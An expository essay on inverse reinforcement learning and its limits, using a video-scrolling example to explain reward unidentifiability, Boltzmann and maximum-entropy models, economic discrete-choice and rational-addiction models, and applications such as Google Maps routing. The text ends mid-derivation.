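# Inferring what people want from behaviour that looks suboptimal: inverse reinforcement learning and its limits

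## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goals someone seems to pursue from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, meaning a numerical score for good and bad outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. The reward for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For most human activities nobody knows how to write one, although there may be plenty of recordings of people doing the activity. IRL looks for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour.

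*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), identifies Google Maps as the largest published application. Google engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rewards are relatively easy to infer from route choices because most drivers want to arrive and know roughly how to. Someone who opens a video app meaning to watch for ten minutes and stays for two hours also leaves a long record of choices, but it is much less clear what reward an observer should infer from it.

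### Scrolling as a decision process

The standard description of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A minimal model of scrolling through videos has two states, in the app and out of it. In the app, the person can choose between two actions, "next video" and "stop". Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state. In this model, "next video" always keeps the person in the app, and "stop" always takes them out for the rest of the session. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The person is therefore in the same state at the fortieth video as at the fourth, unless the modeller adds elapsed time to the state.

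The reward function assigns a number to each outcome. Let *v* be the reward of watching one more video and *w* the reward of spending the same amount of time outside the app, whatever the person does with it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current one.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish observers who see the full policy from those who see only trajectories, and regard the second case as more realistic. Suppose an observer logs 100 choices by one person, each at the end of a short video. The person continues 90 times and stops 10 times. Each stop ends a session, so the log covers ten sessions. The natural estimate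 of the policy is a 0.9 probability of continuing, with a margin of error from about 0.83 to 0.94 if the choices are independent. More sessions would narrow the margin but would not add information missing from the log, such as what the person intended when they opened the app.

The value of a state is the total reward the person can expect from there on, with each later step shrunk by a further factor of γ. Someone who never stops collects *v* + γ*v* + γ²*v* and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − γ). With *v* = 1, *w* = 0 and γ = 0.9 that comes to 10, whereas a policy of continuing with probability 0.9 is worth only about 4.7. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

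V(in) = max { *v* + γV(in), *w* + γV(out) }

In words, it is the better of two options: take the video and stay in the app, or take the alternative and stay out. If *v* exceeds *w*, the optimal policy is to continue every time. Real people eventually stop scrolling, but the model doesn't include tiredness. If *w* exceeds *v*, the optimal policy is to stop at the first opportunity. A 90 to 10 mixture is exactly optimal only when the two are equal. Rawat and Rust point out that, ties aside, an optimal policy for any MDP picks a single action in each state. Real people in the same recorded state do different things, so any account of their behaviour has to include a source for that variation.

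### The inverse problem and why it has too many answers

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) characterised its solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and gave three algorithms for finding one. The observer knows the whole MDP except the reward, sees either the policy or a set of trajectories, and must find a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. This original formulation assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

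Ng and Russell's characterisation, as Amin and Singh restate it, is a set of linear inequalities. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a holds those under action *a*, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state if the person keeps to the policy. The left side compares following the policy with taking *a* for one step and then returning to the policy, and the inequality requires that no such deviation does better. For a person who always continues, the condition reduces to (*v* − *w*)/(1 − γ) ≥ 0, or *v* ≥ *w*.

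An observer of this perfectly consistent person can learn only that one inequality. It holds if *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, which describes a person who enjoys the videos. It also holds if *v* = −1 and *w* = −5, as for someone who dislikes the feed but dislikes the alternative more. It even holds if *v* = *w*, when nothing matters to the person. A constant reward like this makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour the observer sees. Amin and Singh show that no sequence of further experiments can rule it out.

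Some of the ambiguity in the inferred reward is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes the units but not the incentives. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The rest of the ambiguity reflects a real lack of information, because two rewards with different implications can both make the observed policy optimal. Potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the policy in the observed environment, is one systematic source of this ambiguity. Better data from the same environment do not resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing that the problem stays ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

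Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards that fit. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a rule of this kind returns *v* = 1 and *w* = 0 for the person who always continues, the strongest liking for videos that the scale allows. The behaviour fits *v* = 0.51 and *w* = 0.50 just as well, so the strength of the inferred preference comes entirely from the rule. Later methods use other rules, such as maximum entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible to the data.

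The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as iterating over two coupled steps. In Rawat and Rust's account, an outer loop proposes a reward and an inner loop solves the MDP for the policy that reward implies. The algorithm then compares this policy with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the reward, repeating until the match stops improving.

### Why anyone wants a reward rather than a copy

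An observer who only wants to predict the next choice could copy the policy without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by learning to reproduce the response the log records for each situation. For the scroller, the copied policy chooses "continue" with probability 0.9.

The copy fails when the situation changes. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat the main purpose of IRL as carrying behaviour over to new environments or additional constraints by planning again with the recovered reward. Rawat and Rust cite a demonstration with a simulated four-legged robot. After researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on a transferable reward found a new way to crawl. Ng and Russell gave further reasons to infer a reward. It is often a far shorter description of behaviour than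 a policy is, and it may be of interest in itself, for instance to a biologist who studies what an animal is trying to achieve.

The argument for wanting a reward has a problem, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the app inserts a pause that lowers the value of each video to the person by 0.5. With *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, they keep watching, because a video is still worth 0.5 to them. With *v* = 0.2 and *w* = 0, they stop, even though both rewards predicted identical behaviour before the pause. Lazzati and Metelli point out more generally that rewards that agree on the observed behaviour may lead to different policies in the new setting, so somebody has to supply a criterion for choosing between them.

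### The same problem in economics

Economists reached this problem earlier and independently. Since the 1980s, they have estimated dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of options while considering future consequences. Economists use these models to infer the preferences that would produce those choices. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) gives the typical cases of workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, and physicians deciding on treatments.

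Kang proves that the standard economic model and the maximum-entropy version of IRL are equivalent, though they explain random-looking choices differently. In the economic version, each option carries a small private bonus or penalty that changes from moment to moment. The person sees these and picks the best option, but the observer can't see them. In the IRL version, there is no such private information, and the person gains something from varying their choices. If the bonuses and penalties follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with matching scale, both versions give identical probabilities for every action. Someone who stops because a friend has just rung and someone who stops at random can therefore leave the same log. Rawat and Rust find the IRL explanation odd as psychology, since it is unclear why anybody should care about the randomness of their own policy, but no record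 of states and actions can show which explanation is right.

Economists mostly want to forecast the effect of an untried policy and judge whether it would make people better off. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the rate, so past data offer little evidence about the effect of a tax cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. IRL researchers more often want a machine that performs a task well, such as driving, and can sometimes tolerate a wrong reward if the machine still performs well. But a wrong reward is a problem for an economist making claims about welfare, and for anyone who wants to know whether a person is glad they spent two hours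 in the app.

In an economic study with almost the same structure as the scrolling model, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) examined readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue or leave. To obtain a single answer, they fixed the reward of leaving at zero, which treats *w* as known. Their model accurately predicted how readers would change their behaviour in a field experiment, which is good evidence that such assumptions can work. Rawat and Rust nevertheless call this type of assumption "far from innocuous". If it is false, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly while its rewards are wrong and its forecasts for changed conditions fail. For late-evening scrolling, *w* includes the value of sleep, and much of the dispute is about how large *w* is.

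### What makes behaviour look suboptimal

An observer who calls a choice suboptimal is measuring it against a standard that the observer supplied. Describing two hours of scrolling as a mistake takes four assumptions, any of which could be false: a reward (tomorrow's alertness is worth more than another forty videos), beliefs (the person knew how late it was), a set of options (they could have put the phone down) and a planner, which is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy.

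Economists who use revealed preference, the convention that people's choices show what they prefer, hold the last three fixed and infer the reward from the behaviour. Platforms do something similar when they rank content by engagement, the clicks and watch time they can measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young adults in the United States through surveys and a feed-design task, and found that ranking by stated preferences could improve feeds and user satisfaction. Participants thought that platforms keep using engagement metrics because these suit the platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values. The task asked people to design feeds for imagined users, which is quite different from using their own. The results are good evidence that stated and revealed preferences diverge, but they do not establish that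 the stated preference is the true one. Treating the revealed preference as true is also an assumption.

If the assumed reward is wrong, the person may be choosing well by a standard the observer left out. Perhaps the videos provide company, or a way to put off thinking about the next day. This reading still treats the person as rational, but adds motives to the assumed reward.

The observer may instead be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, fuller pack will infer that they like paying more for less. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot's estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. On this reading, the behaviour is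 a response to hidden constraints, which are limits on what the person can or may do that the observer left out.

False beliefs produce a similar illusion. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model people whose actions are poor in the real world but close to optimal in the world as they imagine it. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, estimating those beliefs helped infer people's goals more accurately. Because planning relies on beliefs, this model fits the interpretation in which a biased planner errs in a consistent direction, such as someone who always expects the next video to be the last one they watch.

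It is easiest to tell a bad planner from a person with an unusual reward when the reward is known independently. Axel Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied where professional tennis players direct their serves. Because the rules of tennis define the reward, the researchers could trace poor serving choices to distorted beliefs about what wins points. No such rules define the reward for an evening at home, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that when an observer knows neither the reward nor how rational the person is, observing the person's policy is not enough to separate the two.

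On the remaining reading, the fault is also in the planner, but the person mostly does what is best for them and only sometimes slips, at random. This reading requires the observer to add very little to the original problem. Reddy and colleagues name random noise, along with known cognitive biases, as the usual way of modelling suboptimal actions.

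## Treating departures from the optimum as random error

A model that allows no errors can explain the scroller's 90 continuations and 10 stops only if the scroller is exactly indifferent between continuing and stopping. The same would be true of a single stop after 10,000 continuations. The smallest fix is to assume that people usually take the better option but sometimes slip, and that they make large mistakes less often than small ones. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model then allows any recorded behaviour, even if no nontrivial reward would make it optimal. They think this matters for modelling people, who often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks.

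### The Boltzmann rule

The standard version of this assumption, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(*a*) = exp(βQ(*a*)) / Σ exp(βQ(*a′*))

Here Q(*a*) is the value of taking action *a* now, including whatever follows from it, and the sum is over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly value influences choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability that they choose an optimal action approaches 1.

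One derivation starts from the observer's ignorance. Suppose the observer knows the average value that the person's choices achieve and nothing else about how they choose. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out set, the one with the largest −Σ *p* log *p*, because any other would contain a pattern for which the observer has no evidence. Maximising this quantity, while holding the average value fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives one condition for each action:

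−log *p*(*a*) − 1 + βQ(*a*) − μ = 0

The multipliers β and μ enforce the two requirements. Solving for *p*(*a*) gives a constant times exp(βQ(*a*)), which is the Boltzmann rule.

With two options, the rule reduces to a statement about odds:

ln [P(continue) / P(stop)] = β [Q(continue) − Q(stop)]

If each of the scroller's choices is treated as a single step with β = 1, the preference gap is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The margin of error on the 0.9 gives a range of about 1.6 to 2.8. The size of the gap also depends on β, because behaviour determines only the product of β and the gap. With β = 2 the gap would be 1.10, and with β = 0.5 it would be 4.39. The sign is the same for any positive β, so the inferred preference is still to continue.

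The rule also has a psychological derivation. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes work by Ortega and Braun on a person who starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy for finding out which is best. The Boltzmann rule is the optimal policy for such a person, whose occasional poor choices result from not thinking for longer. The same paper lists successful uses of the rule in explaining how people bet, where they look in adverts and how the brain makes decisions. An observer can therefore use the rule without deciding which account of the mind is correct.

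### Maximum causal entropy IRL, step by step

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this reasoning from single choices to whole trajectories. They describe each state by features, such as a road's type and speed, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that a policy with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Many policies match those counts, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

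A later version replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy. Ordinary entropy counts all the randomness in a trajectory, including randomness from the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what they know at the time. Gleave and Toyer call the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and still defends it as the "least biased" explanation of the data. "Least biased" means that the observer adds little to the data, which does not establish whether people really choose this way.

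The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and repeats three operations. For the scroller, the only feature is the number of videos watched, with weight *v*. We fix *w* at 0, β at 1 and γ at 0.9, and start from *v* = 0.

The backward pass works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It uses a "soft" Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum:

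V(in) = ln [exp(*v* + γV(in)) + exp(*w* + γV(out))]

With *v* = 0, repeated substitution converges to V(in) ≈ 1.80, and the Boltzmann rule then gives a 0.835 probability of continuing. This is surprisingly high for videos worth no more than the alternative. The reason is that the soft value includes a bonus for having a choice, and in this model the person has a choice in the app but none outside it.

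The forward pass follows that policy from the start of a session and adds up the expected features, discounting later videos by γ. The total is 3.36 videos per session.

The gradient is the observed count minus the expected count. If the ten logged sessions vary in length as they would with a constant 0.9 chance of continuing, the observed discounted count is 4.74. This exceeds the expected count by 1.38, so the algorithm raises *v* and runs both passes again. It stops at *v* ≈ 0.125, where the two counts match and the model's probability of continuing is 0.9.

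This reward is much smaller than 2.20 because a sequential model attributes part of the gap to the present video and the rest to the future. Continuing is worth 0.125 now plus 0.9 × 2.303 for being in the app at the next choice, or 2.20 in total. The one-step gap correctly estimates the reward only for someone who looks no further than the next video.

The method is popular partly because it is easy to fit. Rawat and Rust note that its gradient is the same as that of maximum likelihood, so matching the feature counts also finds the weights that make the log most probable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that a standard form of the problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at an answer that is only locally best. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it also proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in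 proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded trajectories. This guarantee holds even when the person doesn't follow the model, but the weights then converge on the model's best fit to the behaviour, which may be far from what the person values.

### The Bayesian alternative

Maximum entropy IRL returns one reward, whereas *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assigns a probability to every reward. The observer starts with a prior, which is how plausible each reward is before any data, and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the recorded choices. A Boltzmann rule gives the probability of the choices, with a parameter for the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Exact calculation is impractical, so an algorithm samples rewards using a random walk that spends more time where the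 probability is higher, then averages the samples.

The observer uses the prior to make assumptions about the reward explicit, such as that most states matter little or that a few states are goals. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case, equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one particular prior. In tests on simulated agents, some of which had learned imperfectly or planned only a limited number of steps ahead, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than the original algorithm did.

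The two methods also make different assumptions about how the person expects to choose in future. The Bayesian version calculates the value of each action as if every later choice will be perfect, even though the current one may be a mistake. With the same settings as before, continuing is then worth 10*v* and stopping is worth 0, so a gap of 2.20 implies *v* ≈ 0.22. Maximum causal entropy gave 0.125 for the same behaviour.

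Ziebart and colleagues also objected that the Bayesian version can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three such routes connect two places, and two of them begin on the same road. The Bayesian version models a driver as choosing one turn at a time, so the driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, the driver takes each route a third of the time. The practical objection to Bayesian IRL is scale. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, whereas descendants of the maximum entropy method had learned rewards from images and for simulated robots.

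### Two meanings of the same randomness

Dynamic discrete choice models arrive at the Boltzmann formula without assuming that the person makes errors. The person always picks the best option, but its value includes private bonuses and penalties that only they can see. If these are independent standard Gumbel variables, the difference between any two follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the person continues is then 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is how much more continuing is worth than the alternative before the private terms are added. A gap of 2.20 gives a probability of 0.9.

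The two interpretations give the same predictions of the next choice, but they can lead to opposite judgements about the person's welfare. If the reward of stopping is set at 0, the one-step gap of 2.20 makes continuing worth 2.20. If the ten stops were slips, the person gets an average reward of 0.9 × 2.20 ≈ 1.98 per choice. Removing the app's stop button would raise this to 2.20, making them better off by 0.22 per choice. If the person had reasons for the ten stops, such as a ringing phone or a need for sleep, each stop was the best option at that moment. Their average reward is then ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and removing the button would make them worse off by about 0.1 per choice. The difference between the two averages is the entropy of a 90 to 10 choice. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic model this entropy term is the expected value of the rewards that the observer cannot see.

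A designer who wants to know whether autoplay serves people well would therefore need to know why they stop, which the log does not record. The two interpretations agree on the ninety continuations. Under both, the person usually prefers to continue, which implies that the feed is serving them well most of the time.

### Evidence from the road

The best-known early test of maximum entropy IRL used data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks and modelled a network of more than 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the remainder and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. The model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

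On average, the model's predictions matched 78.79 per cent of the route distance. Rawat and Rust report this as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly, but the figure measures shared distance. The model matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 52.98 per cent of trips. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.38 per cent of the distance, and a Boltzmann model of individual turns matched 77.30 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, but most of the accuracy came from knowing the driver's destination and that taxi drivers prefer quick routes.

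Google later applied the method on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used a stricter measure, the share of trips for which the predicted route exactly matched the one driven. For cars worldwide, this share rose from about 43 per cent under a hand-tuned system to about 50 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The published gains range from that figure to 24 per cent, for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so the app's suggestions may have influenced some of the routes being predicted.

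The comparisons in those nine cities give some idea of how much the noise assumption helps. With the same highly detailed reward, a method that plans a single best route matched 46.8 per cent of car trips, and maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1 per cent. The Bayesian approach matched 49.9 per cent, which suggests that the choice between the two noise models matters little for this purpose. The detail of the reward mattered more, since maximum entropy IRL matched only 45.2 per cent with a simple weighted sum of road features.

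In a newer, smaller application, Zhao and Liang applied an adversarial extension of the method to taxi trajectories in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust attribute its success partly to the predictability of road networks, where a turn reliably leads to the road shown on the map, and partly to the study's aim of matching observed routes rather than forecasting responses to change. All three studies concern people with a definite destination who mostly know how to reach it. They are good evidence that noise models predict competent behaviour well, but they provide little evidence about behaviour that people regret.

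### Errors that always point the same way

Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but habits do not. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by three routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. An observer who knows that the commuter wants the shortest walk, and who uses the Boltzmann rule, still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because the rule treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones. In IRL the observer doesn't know the reward, and so wrongly infers that the commuter likes something about the longer route.

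With two options and a positive β, the formula never gives the worse option a probability above one half, so noise cannot explain why a scroller who prefers to stop would continue 90 times out of 100. If the scroller makes the same misjudgement after every video, the model counts each of the 90 continuations as evidence that they enjoy the feed. Collecting 1,000 choices in the same proportions would only make the observer more confident in the estimate of 2.20.

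Google's model turned a consistent mismatch into a reward. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This improved the routes, but drivers weren't choosing the road because they liked passing the gate. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after careful filtering of the data, their method learns some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

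A model that treats departures from the optimum as random error can fit behaviour well even when that assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance has a maximum entropy explanation. If the person decides in some other way, the method still returns a definite reward, which may not be theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and that accurate inference needs richer models of bounded rationality.

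Defenders of the noise model can reply that any replacement has to specify which errors people make and be practical to compute. Laidlaw and Dragan's proposal keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to whole policies. It assumes that a person settles on one way of behaving, more likely a good one than a bad one, and sticks to it. If someone has taken the longer route for four days, the model predicts that they will take it on the fifth. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players far more accurately than the standard rule, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. But Laidlaw and Dragan had to approximate it with neural networks, and they already knew the game's reward. When the reward is unknown, an observer who allows for habits can conclude much less from a hundred choices by one person, because those choices count as something closer to a single choice.

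Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the standard rule remains in wide use despite its failures. It needs little data, carries over readily to new settings and leads to an optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. These are sound reasons to use it as a default for predicting drivers, who mostly get where they want to go. But these advantages don't support the conclusion that the scroller wants to keep watching, because the rule assumes, before the observer has seen any data, that a person choosing between two options picks the better one at least half the time.

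## Treating the behaviour as optimal for a richer reward

If the observer adds a missing motive to the reward, the scroller's 90 continuations can look like good planning. For example, each video might make the next one more appealing. Economists have developed this idea furthest for addiction, even though addiction seems the least promising case for it.

### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even people with strong addictions usually plan ahead and have stable preferences. They included addictions to work, religion and television as well as to cigarettes, alcohol and cocaine.

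Their model adds one quantity to the person's state, a stock *S* that represents the lasting physical and mental effects of past consumption. In discrete steps, the stock changes as follows:

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + c_t

Here c_t is consumption at step *t*, and δ is the share of the stock that fades at each step. The person chooses how much to consume so as to maximise

U = Σ γᵗ u(y_t, c_t, S_t)

within a budget, where y_t is consumption of everything else. Becker and Murphy worked in continuous time and also let people spend money on reducing the stock, but the logic is the same.

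To solve the model they assumed a quadratic reward. Once the person has made the best choice of *y*, the part that depends on *c* and *S* is

F = α_c c + α_S S + ½α_cc c² + ½α_SS S² + α_cS cS − μpc

where *p* is the price and μ is the value to the person of a little more money. The coefficients α_cc and α_SS are negative, so the benefit of each extra unit shrinks. If α_cS is positive, a larger stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more now.

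A positive α_cS is not enough for addiction, because a person who plans ahead also counts the future cost of adding to the stock. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. This happens exactly when

(ρ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

where ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future (γ = e^(−ρ) for one step). People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to addiction, and so are people for whom the effects of past consumption fade quickly.

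Harmful addictions, such as heavy drinking, and beneficial ones, such as jogging, can both meet this condition. Becker and Murphy call an addiction harmful if a larger stock lowers the person's utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. The person also develops tolerance to a harmful good, so the same amount gives less satisfaction than it used to.

Becker and Murphy's model reproduces several patterns that look irrational. Consumption of a strongly addictive good falls to zero if the stock of past consumption is below a tipping point, and climbs to a high level if the stock is above it. A stressful period, such as a divorce, can push someone past the tipping point and leave them addicted after the stress has ended. The model also implies that stopping abruptly, or going "cold turkey", is the rational way to end a strong addiction.

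Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them consuming. If this is true of someone who scrolls for two hours after a bad day, blocking the app would make them unhappier.

### Foresight and hidden harm

That conclusion depends on the person taking future harm into account. Suppose each video adds one unit to a stock of tiredness, a tenth of which fades at each step, and each unit lowers the person's reward by *h* per step whether or not they are still in the app. With γ = 0.9, the tiredness from one more video then lowers their discounted future reward by 0.9*h*/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 4.74*h*.

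If each choice concerns only one video and its after-effects, and β = 1, the 90 to 10 split again gives a gap of 2.20. That is the video's value after subtracting the harm if the person takes the tiredness into account, or before subtracting it if they ignore the tiredness. Both people would produce the same log, but if *h* is 0.5, the harm comes to 2.37, and each video leaves the person who ignores the tiredness worse off by 0.17.

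Becker and Murphy proposed a way to tell such people apart. If a price rise is coming, someone who looks ahead will cut back on an addictive good now, because the habit will soon cost more to maintain, while a myopic person will wait until the price goes up. They also cited an estimate that, 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent. They argued that news of distant harm could not have had such a large effect if most smokers were myopic.

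Later evidence partly supports this view. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated people. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* showed that earlier findings in favour of the model were very fragile, and proposed a better test based on monthly cigarette consumption. When US states enacted tax rises, consumption fell after the announcement but before the tax took effect.

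This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that the model also implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others. Foresight alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a smoker who wants to quit and expects to find it hard also has a reason to cut down before a tax rise. In Becker and Murphy's model, present and future behaviour belong to a single consistent plan. They contrast this with theories in which two personalities compete for control, and one joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other.

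Because scrolling is free, a platform could test for foresight by announcing a pause between videos from next month, rather than a price rise, and checking whether people scroll less before then. A log of ordinary sessions has no such announcement, so an observer who fits the addiction model to it has to assume that people look ahead.

### Fitting the addiction model to short videos

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a version of the model to two sets of logs. One covers 10,000 volunteers and about 1.02 million interactions on a mobile short-video platform. The other, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 users of the app Kuaishou, nearly all of whom had been shown all 3,327 videos in the set. They treated a gap of more than an hour between videos as the start of a new session.

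For each video *j*, consumption C_j is the logarithm of the watch time, log₁₀(1 + t_j). The stock T_j adds up consumption from earlier in the session, with a discount for fading. Xu and colleagues then estimated this equation by least squares:

p_j = aC_j − ½bC_j² + kC_jT_j + error

Here p_j stands for the person's utility from the video, *a* is the initial benefit of watching, and *b* measures how quickly further watching loses its value. The coefficient *k* measures how strongly past watching reinforces present watching. (Xu and colleagues call it *w*, the letter used above for the reward of leaving the app.)

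They found that *k* was above zero in both datasets, which they interpret as evidence of addiction. They interpret *a*/*b* as the duration of addiction, and report averages of 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for KuaiRec. The reinforcement was close to zero among people who rarely watched short videos. Data from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no addictive pattern, which suggests that fitting the equation to a log does not always produce this result.

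The main difficulty is measuring utility, which platforms don't record. Xu and colleagues instead added the predicted probability of a click to the share of the video that the person watched. Someone who watches a 20-second video to the end out of habit scores as highly as someone who loved it. Watch time also appears on both sides of the equation, since it determines both the share watched and C_j.

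A positive *k* therefore means that, at a given watch time, people who have just watched more tend to score higher on clicks and completion. Reinforcement could cause this, but so could a free evening, or a recommendation system that learns during the session what the person likes. Even with a perfect measure of utility, *k* would not show whether the habit was harmful, because it corresponds to Becker and Murphy's α_cS. Harm depends on how the stock itself affects the person, and the equation has no separate term for that.

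In the main analysis, the stock also fades by 90 per cent with each video, so it reflects little more than the last one or two. Xu and colleagues tried slower rates and found that *a*/*b* hardly changed. But a stock that fades within a minute or two can't represent lost sleep or a habit that builds up over months.

The "addiction durations" need similar care. In the equation, *a*/*b* is the amount of watching at which one video stops adding to the score when the stock is zero. This satiation point is on a logarithmic scale, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they convert it to minutes. They note that an earlier study found a similar average viewing time of 5.63 minutes, but that study was about video lectures. A duration of 6.7 minutes also seems too short to describe the addiction of someone who stays for two hours.

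Xu and colleagues then built AddictSim, a language model trained to imitate viewers, with the fitted equation as its reward. It predicted total consumption per session somewhat better than the best standard training method did, with an average error on the volunteer data of 2.03 summed log units rather than 2.28. When they simulated a feed with more varied and less popular videos, the satiation point fell from 6.7 to about 2.3 minutes, and *k* became negative. No real person watched the rearranged feeds, so this result is a hypothesis to test in a field experiment.

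The paper recommends varied feeds to protect teenagers, but it also suggests that platforms could use the same mechanisms to "optimize platform growth". A scheduling algorithm could use the simulator to keep adults coming back without tiring them out. The fitted equation is equally useful for both purposes because it describes what keeps people watching but not whether they benefit.

### Adding the cost of attention

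A choice can also look careless because attention takes effort. Someone who starts a video without checking its length may be acting sensibly if checking is more trouble than it's worth. Economists call this rational inattention, which Christopher Sims pioneered. The person decides how carefully to look, forms a belief from what they see, and acts on it. They maximise expected utility minus a penalty for the effort of looking.

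Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied this idea to about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. Most IRL methods take it for granted that people are maximising some reward. Hoiles and colleagues first tested whether any utility function could rationalise the behaviour, using two conditions. The first is that, given what people seem to believe when they choose action *a*, no other action *b* would have been better on average:

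Σ_x P(x|a)[u(x,a) − u(x,b)] ≥ 0

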